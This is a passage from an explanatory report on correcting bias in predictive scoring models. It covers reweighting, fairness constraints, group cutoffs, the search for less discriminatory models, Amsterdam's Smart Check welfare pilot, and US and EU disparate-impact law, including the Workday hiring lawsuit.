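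Which measure to equalise depends on whom the mistakes hurt. A reliable borrower is harmed when a lender refuses her, which is a reason to compare true positive rates in lending. With fraud scores, false alarms harm honest claimants, so false positive rates matter more. Both rates depend on the labels, so an operator that suspects its labels reflect prejudice may do better to compare selection rates, which do not use them.

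### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. The analyst works out how often each combination of group and label would occur if the two were unrelated, and divides that by how often it does occur:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 applicants, 400 of them women. It hired 250 of the applicants, including 50 women.

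| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 50 | 2.00 | 100 |
| Hired men | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |
| Rejected women | 350 | 0.86 | 300 |
| Rejected men | 400 | 1.13 | 450 |

The employer hired 12.5% of the women and 33% of the men, but in the weighted data the hiring rate is 25% for both. Training multiplies the penalty for each case by its weight, so a mistake about a hired woman carries more than twice the penalty of a mistake about a hired man.

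Reweighting works well when the way cases were collected created a false link between group and label. In the earlier example of welfare investigations, 40 of the 100 women checked and 10 of the 100 men had broken the rules, but the rates differed only because investigators had selected women and men differently. Reweighting gives each female offender a weight of 0.625 and each male offender 2.5, so that offenders make up 25% of each group by weight. That is still too high, because only about 10% of all claimants break the rules. A model trained on the reweighted cases would treat both sexes alike but overestimate the risk for both.

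Reweighting does not correct a wrong label. In the earlier example of the prejudiced managers, the 20 capable women they rejected keep the label "not hired", so reweighting raises capable women's score only from 0.6 to 0.7, while capable men still score 1.0. With 50 places, the employer would still take only men. The employer needs a new label, such as grades from assessors who cannot see names, just as the hospital programme needed a measure of health instead of cost.

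The formula also assumes that group and label should be unrelated, so it would remove even real differences, such as the longer job searches of older Austrians.

### Changing what training minimises

An operator can leave the data alone and change the goal of training instead. Training under a fairness constraint looks for the model with the lowest average error among those whose gap between groups stays below a limit. A common way to do this is to add the gap to the quantity that training minimises:

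total = average error + λ × gap between groups

The developer raises λ until the gap is small enough. In the earlier example, Model 1 had an average error of 7.5% and a gap of 25 percentage points, while Model 2 had an average error of 8.2% and a gap of 2 points. Model 2 has the lower total once λ exceeds about 0.03, so a developer needs to give the gap only a small weight to prefer Model 2.

Another approach minimises the model's error rate for whichever group has the highest one. The developer trains a model, finds the group with the highest error rate, gives that group's cases more weight and trains again. The developer repeats these steps until the highest error rate stops falling. This approach also favours Model 2.

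Neither method helps much when a group's records are uninformative, as with the low-income mortgage applicants. Post-training lets language model developers make similar corrections, but less precisely, and it can apparently overcorrect, as in the models that now favour women.

### Separate cutoffs for each group

The easiest correction is to change the decision and leave the model as it is. A lender can give every group a true positive rate of 75% by setting each group's cutoff at the score that three quarters of that group's reliable past borrowers reach. The lender needs outcomes for past applicants and must know each new applicant's group, but it does not have to retrain the model, so it can apply the method to a score it buys from someone else.

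Separate cutoffs work when a score is consistently too low for one group. If women score 7 points lower than men who are equally likely to repay, lowering the cutoff for women by 7 points cancels the error.

Changing the cutoff cannot supply missing information. In the earlier example of credit files, the lender approved 33% of people with long files and 21% of people with short ones. Lowering the cutoff for short files from 620 to about 611 closes that gap. But among the people the lender then approves, about 82% of those with long files truly exceed 620, compared with only 56% of those with short files.

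*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes the same effect in risk scores generally. Groups whose outcomes are harder to predict get less extreme scores, so their members are likely to be scarce among the people selected by score. Only better data, such as rent or bank-account records, can help a lender distinguish between members of these groups.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

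Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. Training usually involves some randomness, such as in the choice of cases a model learns from, so repeating it produces a slightly different model each time. An operator can compare these models to look for a less discriminatory alternative, one that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

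In a basic search, the operator sets a minimum accuracy, trains many models, discards those below the minimum and measures the gap of each remaining model on cases it was not trained on. The operator then picks the model with the smallest gap and measures its gap again on fresh cases, because the smallest gap among 100 models is partly due to luck.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested this method on Adult, a public dataset about people's incomes. They retrained one type of model up to 100 times on random samples of the data and repeated the search 2,000 times. The more models they trained, the smaller the chosen model's gap was on fresh data, on average, and the model's usefulness did not decline. However, the search rarely found the model with the smallest gap on fresh data, and its chance of doing so fell as the number of models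 grew.

Laufer and colleagues also explain why measuring a rival model on old data cannot by itself prove that an alternative exists. A rule could approve exactly the people who repaid in the lender's development data and everyone who applied later. It would be perfectly accurate on the first dataset and have no gap on the second, but it would be useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative as a model that reasonable people should expect to be at least as accurate on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller gap. People can still disagree about what to expect, for instance when someone proposes replacing a simple formula with a complex one that may have memorised its training data.

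A company may object that a search could go on forever. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but that an efficient method can come very close if the company knows enough about the population. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for when to stop. The company states in advance what it costs to train one more model (c) and what reducing the gap by one percentage point is worth (b). It stops when the expected reduction from another model falls below c/b. If a model costs $500 to train and a point is worth $100,000, that threshold is 0.005 points.

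The expected reduction is unknown, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. The limit holds with high probability, and the company could show it to a court. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each further model shrank to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten.

These numbers come from repeating one training procedure, so they suggest only that this kind of search takes little effort. The sixty models used the same inputs and label, so their results don't show what different inputs would achieve. Using mortgage lending, *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* similarly argues that researchers have mostly searched within one type of model and should compare types as well.

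According to interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), some lenders build thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best, while others do much less. One participant complained of "no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative. That may well be right for small improvements, but the alternative may not remove most of the gap. If the search keeps a faulty label, the models it finds will still predict the wrong outcome, even if they do so more fairly.

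### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The best-documented field test of reweighting comes from Amsterdam. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. The city had reason to be careful, because that year the Dutch learned that their national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

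Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its AI system, Smart Check, to send fewer people to investigators and to be right about more of them, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

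The model used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether it was "worth investigating", a category the city admitted was open to interpretation. Over half of these cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants.

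Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examines the results in detail. The city could not legally share personal records, so the journalists sent it their tests and received group totals. The results for the original model depend heavily on the measure used.

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
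| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were not worth investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantages non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others were worth investigating. Because these rates differ, the equation at the start of this section makes some conflict between the measures unavoidable.

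Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was probably not the best choice, because if 90% of a group had made errors, the city could wrongly flag everyone else and the share would still be only 10%. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but the difference was 70% among applicants not worth investigating.

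The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, at no risk to the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

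The team then reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave cases worth investigating less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one, and it did the opposite with the remaining cases. The gap in the city's chosen measure almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged grew substantially, as did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not looked at parents. It did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which stayed the same.

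In internal tests, the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so the city piloted it on real applications, against the wishes of the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's objections had already led the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council said the experiment should end, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

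The pilot ran for about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The disparities had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

Lighthouse Reports blames the excess flags on a cutoff that was too low. The model had learned from data in which most cases were worth investigating, so it overestimated risk for everyone, much as in the example of the reported women. Raising the cutoff would easily have corrected for this.

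The reversal is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of everyone, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 22% nearly one time in five. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from those the city used to check its correction. Reweighting by nationality might have overcorrected, but this would not directly explain why the gap between men and women reversed, since the city never tried to correct that gap. The test does show that a correction may work on old cases but fail on new ones.

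Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to refine the model, but he accepted that the city could not say for certain that it was not discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city shelved the project in the autumn of 2024. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

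The city's public description of the tool is out of date. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the tool as out of use but still states that it treats groups more equally than staff do and is better at choosing which applications to investigate.

### What a correction costs and who pays

A common objection to all these methods is that they reduce accuracy. Equal selection rates must do so when predictions are perfect and the groups repay at different rates. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would approve 80 of 100 applicants in one group and 60 of 100 in another. If each good loan earns 1 unit, it would make 140. If it equalised the selection rates by refusing 20 reliable applicants in the first group, it would make 120, a loss of 14%.

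Real lenders are far below this limit. On the same scale, the imaginary lender from the beginning of the report earned 68 (110 good loans, minus 7 bad ones at a cost of 6 each). The gap between 68 and 120 leaves plenty of room for rules that have equal selection rates and earn at least as much. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this argument and conclude that the limit is unlikely to excuse a company in practice. However, such a rule may need information that the lender does not have, so it may exist without anyone being able to find it.

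The measured losses in accuracy are small. The search on the Adult data lost none, and lenders that run such searches commonly accept a loss of 1–2%. But these searches exclude any model that loses much accuracy, so they could only find small losses. They do not show how much accuracy would be lost by closing a large gap completely.

A more serious objection is that an operator can reach equality by making people worse off. The imaginary lender could equalise its true positive rates, 85% in group A and 70% in group B, by refusing another 12 reliable people in A, which would help nobody in B. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* rules this out by requiring a less discriminatory alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups as the original. The paper also provides a statistical test of whether the available data are consistent with there being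 no such alternative.

That safeguard is too strict for some decisions. If an employer has 50 places and has been unfairly giving most of them to men, any fair correction will take places from some men. The objection to such a loss is strong when nobody gains from it, but much weaker when the place goes to someone with an equal or better claim.

Separate cutoffs also mean that two people with the same score can get different decisions. In the credit-file example, an applicant with an estimate of 615 gets a loan if her file is short but is refused if it is long. As far as the lender can tell, the two applicants are equally good risks, so the one who is refused has a fair complaint. The complaint is weaker when the score is wrong for one group. If women's scores are 7 points too low, a single cutoff treats equally reliable women and men differently.

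Searching among models avoids using anyone's group in the decision, but an applicant whom one model would have approved may be refused a loan because the lender chose another, equally accurate model. A lender that uses the first model it trains also leaves such cases to chance, so it seems reasonable to choose between equally accurate models by picking the one with the smaller gap between groups.

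### Leaving the decision to people

Some critics want governments to abandon these systems rather than correct them. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and for agencies to stop using them immediately, as van Trigt reports in *Amnesty International* (2026). Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, objected to Smart Check, arguing that a city should not judge people by predictions from past data. He also warned that correcting for migration background could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing.

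Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check and went back to caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision, with its own biases.

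It would be wrong to treat this as a reason to keep any model that matches human performance.

Smart Check cost over half a million euros, but in the pilot it was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, so the city gave up little by stopping it.

An agency can also keep an algorithm's scores but change how it acts on them. Since 2022, the Dutch benefits agency Dienst Toeslagen has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and it offers them a personal adviser. Over 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, and the agency had found most of them through the algorithm, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). If the algorithm flags a parent by mistake, the main consequence is an unwanted offer of help.

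That holds only if the help stays separate from enforcement. In May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit found serious flaws in the algorithm and warned that the agency could use what parents told their advisers for fraud detection. Colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register.

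## What anti-discrimination law requires of these systems

In the United States and the European Union, a court can sometimes hold an employer or lender responsible for an unintended gap in outcomes between groups. The protection depends on whether the gap concerns sex, age or income, and on whether the decision is about a job, a loan or a home. US federal agencies stopped enforcing much of this law in 2025 and 2026, but the statutes remain and private parties can still sue.

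### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The disparate impact doctrine dates from Griggs v. Duke Power Co., a 1971 Supreme Court case. A power company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate, and neither had much bearing on job performance. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

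Suppose an employer's model selects 200 of 500 men (40%) and 140 of 500 women (28%) for interviews. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 trials. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, sets out the three steps a Title VII claim would then follow.

The women first have to show that a particular practice caused the gap. They might find that the model deducts points for career breaks, and that without the deduction it would select 36% of women. If the model is too complex for them to separate its elements, Title VII lets them challenge the whole decision process as one practice.

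The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It might present evidence that people with career breaks perform worse in this job. If it succeeds, a ratio of 0.70 can be lawful, but the women can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap, such as a work test, that the employer refuses to adopt.

Disparate-impact law matters for predictive models because a claim of disparate treatment usually requires proof of motive, unless the system openly uses the protected trait. If an employer's model deducts points for career breaks, its developers may never have noticed. Without disparate-impact law, women harmed by the deduction would have to prove that the employer chose the model because it would hurt women. Opponents of the doctrine answer that judges have long experience detecting hidden motives behind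 neutral rules, but that experience is of little use when a developer had no hidden motive and only trained the model to be accurate.

### The Justice Department's narrower reading

In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel accepted these three steps but made each one easier for employers. It would presume that selection procedures are job-related and let employers defend any practice that rationally serves a valid purpose. Plaintiffs would need strong proof of causation from the start of a case and specific evidence of an alternative that works equally well.

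The weaker test of justification would be especially easy to meet for predictive models. Training gives weight to inputs that help predict the label, so an employer could defend almost any of those inputs as rational. A poor label would fail the test only if it had no plausible connection with the job.

The opinion's main objection is that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites Ricci v. DeStefano, in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. But the Court also said that employers may consider how to design a test that is fair to everyone before they give it. Comparing several models before using any of them looks closer to designing a test than to discarding its results, though courts have not yet settled this.

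The opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Employers can still be liable under Title VII, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing may avoid being accused of acting on sex or race, but it will learn of a gap between groups only when somebody sues.

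### How US law covers sex, age and low income

The table shows the main federal protections against private employers, lenders and landlords. "Impact claims" are claims about unintended disparities.

| | Sex | Age | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Protected, with impact claims | Protected from age 40, with impact claims but an easier defence | Not protected |
| Credit | Protected, impact claims in dispute | Protected, impact claims in dispute | Only income from public assistance, impact claims in dispute |
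| Housing | Protected, with impact claims | Not protected | Not protected |

In age cases, an employer can defend a practice by showing that the practice relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The plaintiff cannot then win by naming a less harmful alternative. Suppose a company rejects applicants with over 20 years' experience because it can't afford senior salaries. A court might accept cost as a reasonable factor, even if the company could have stated the salary and let applicants decide whether to apply.

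Two federal appeals courts have held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants, the people whom screening software affects most. The Act protects only people aged 40 and over, and it allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones.

When a credit score uses age, the law requires the lender to give applicants aged 62 and over at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group. If the lender's data support 30 points for people in their fifties and 20 for people aged 62 and over, the older group must still get at least 30. The rule covers only points for age itself, so it does not settle what happens when another input, such as recent borrowing, lowers older people's scores.

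The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects poor people from discrimination based on the source of their income, but not its amount. A lender may refuse two applicants because each has only $1,200 a month, but it may not accept one who earns that amount as a cleaner and refuse the other because hers comes from public assistance. Some states also forbid landlords from rejecting tenants for using housing vouchers, which is how source of income became an issue in the SafeRent case.

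People who claim benefits from a government agency have less protection against unintended disparities. An equal protection claim under the Constitution requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans although nearly all its beneficiaries were men. A fraud score that ignores sex but flags women more often would probably survive the same challenge.

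### Federal agencies withdraw from lending cases

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set a policy of eliminating the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, followed with a final rule on 22 April 2026. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) concludes that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims and deletes the "effects test" that the rules had recognised since the 1970s. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, but adopted its proposal unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July.

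The CFPB argues mainly that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not support disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an act. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids a landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of a protected trait. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" such traits, and the CFPB says this phrase does not refer to consequences. It adds that fear of liability could lead lenders to consider protected traits when they write their policies, and could deter them from trying cheaper or newer methods.

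Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB replies that a committee report cannot supply what the statute leaves out. Opponents also note that courts must consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional. But a lender can also break the Act's rules on notifying applicants by accident, which weakens this argument.

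The best argument for allowing impact claims under the credit law comes from a 2015 Supreme Court decision, which allowed them under the Fair Housing Act, including its section on home loans. Like the credit law, that section doesn't mention effects. The CFPB responds that the Court barely explained this part of its decision, and that a closely related section of the housing law does mention effects. Only one federal appeals court has squarely held that the credit law allows impact claims, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

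The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the credit law, announced on 7 August 2026 that it would bring no more disparate-impact claims. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* says that neither the credit law nor the agency's general power to stop unfair business practices authorises it to bring them. The statement argues that almost any policy affects groups differently, so officials can choose whom to accuse. It also criticises analysts for guessing people's race from surnames and addresses. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer monitor or enforce its settlements with three car dealers.

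These changes affect the three groups differently. A woman who applies for a mortgage can still bring an impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. That law does not list age or public assistance, so older people and benefit recipients have no similar federal alternative if courts accept the CFPB's reading. For credit cards and car loans, women lose the federal claim too, although some state laws may still help.

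The CFPB expects its rule to reduce lenders' compliance costs but said it lacked the data to quantify the savings, according to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 2026). Opponents fear the rule will increase discrimination, particularly by automated credit models, where intent is hard to prove. Nobody has measured that effect either, because the rule is too recent.

### Two lawsuits against the credit rule

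The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell analysis and software that help lenders comply with fair lending law, so they have a commercial interest in keeping the old rule. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the new rule while the case continues. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). It expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and says the CFPB may well win there.

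The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community development groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) announces it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The announcement says that discrimination persists in disguised forms as lenders adopt AI. But its figures on refusals and subprime loans are for mortgages, where the Fair Housing Act still permits impact claims. Evidence from credit cards or car loans would better show what the new rule takes away.

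### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case about hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes software that helps employers manage job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and received no offers. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests the rejection was automated, but the employer could have used a simple rule, such as a required qualification, rather than AI.

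Workday argued that it was neither Mobley's prospective employer nor an employment agency. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). Under that theory, a company that rejects applicants on an employer's behalf may be liable along with the employer. The judge decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim, not that Workday had discriminated.

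Mobley then asked to bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants. *Plaintiff Derek L. Mobley's Notice of Motion and Motion for Conditional Certification* (2025) relies on his allegations and on written declarations by others who wanted to join. On 16 May 2025 the judge provisionally certified a collective of applicants aged 40 and over, which allowed the lawyers to notify people and invite them to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for certification as a "low bar", because Mobley only had to allege a common policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

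More than 15,000 people have joined the AI bias suit against Workday. In June 2026, the judge also let claims under California law proceed, partly because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger nationwide classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability.

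On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It also says that two companies built the three features in dispute, using different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, the plaintiffs may struggle to identify one practice that harmed them all.

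Workday also points out that, of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because most applications to any employer end that way. A more useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at each employer, with and without the features.

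Nobody in the case has made that comparison for age. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If this is accurate, a claim with 15,000 members still lacks evidence of the statistical gap that a disparate-impact case must show first. The plaintiffs could estimate ages from graduation dates, though some estimates would be wrong. It would be unfortunate if a company could defeat age claims by not recording ages, but the absence of those records is not evidence of discrimination.

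Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to sue individually, and each will need data on many other applicants to prove a disparate impact. Few rejected applicants could afford that. If she keeps it together, the plaintiffs will still have to prove their case.

### State laws on automated decisions

States can keep or extend protections that federal agencies no longer enforce. In California, rules that took effect on 1 October 2025 confirm that the state's job discrimination law covers automated systems, and treat some software vendors as employers' agents. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. These records would help future plaintiffs show whether software had scored them. Workday says most of the people in Mobley's case cannot show this. Courts may also consider whether an employer tested its system for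 bias.

Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Mills calls it the strictest such provision in any state. Its practical effect may be modest, because federal law already holds employers responsible for selection methods they buy.

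A 2024 Colorado law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. The state postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies more on telling people about automated decisions and letting them seek human review. This may help a rejected applicant, but reviewing one person's case will seldom reveal a gap between groups.

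### The European Union

Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally, is unlawful indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer or company must prove there was none. Meta failed to prove this in the Dutch case about job adverts.

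EU law also protects these groups unevenly. EU directives ban sex discrimination both at work and in services such as credit. They ban age discrimination at work but not in lending, although some member states go further. They also let employers justify some differences of treatment by age. No directive bans discrimination against people for being poor. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on property and social origin, but it mainly binds public authorities, so it gives a poor applicant little help against a private lender.

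The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used to screen job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or assess eligibility for public benefits. Developers must examine their data for likely biases, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses. The Act sets no limit on how much results may differ between groups, so a developer could complete every required check and still face a claim of indirect discrimination.

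The Act also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. This permission matters most for traits such as ethnicity and health, because EU data protection law normally prohibits processing such data. Sex, age and income do not have this special protection, so a European lender comparing women with men, or older applicants with younger ones, needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data.

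Two rulings by the EU's highest court give individuals some rights over credit scores. In December 2023 the court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision, a ruling that later shaped the Austrian job-chances case. The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The scoring company may have to show its trade secrets to a court or regulator, which then decides how much to disclose.

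A 70-year-old might learn from an explanation that her short credit history lowered her score, and how a longer one would have changed it. She could then correct an error in her file. But to show that the system disadvantages older people, she would also need other applicants' ages and results, which the ruling does not give her.
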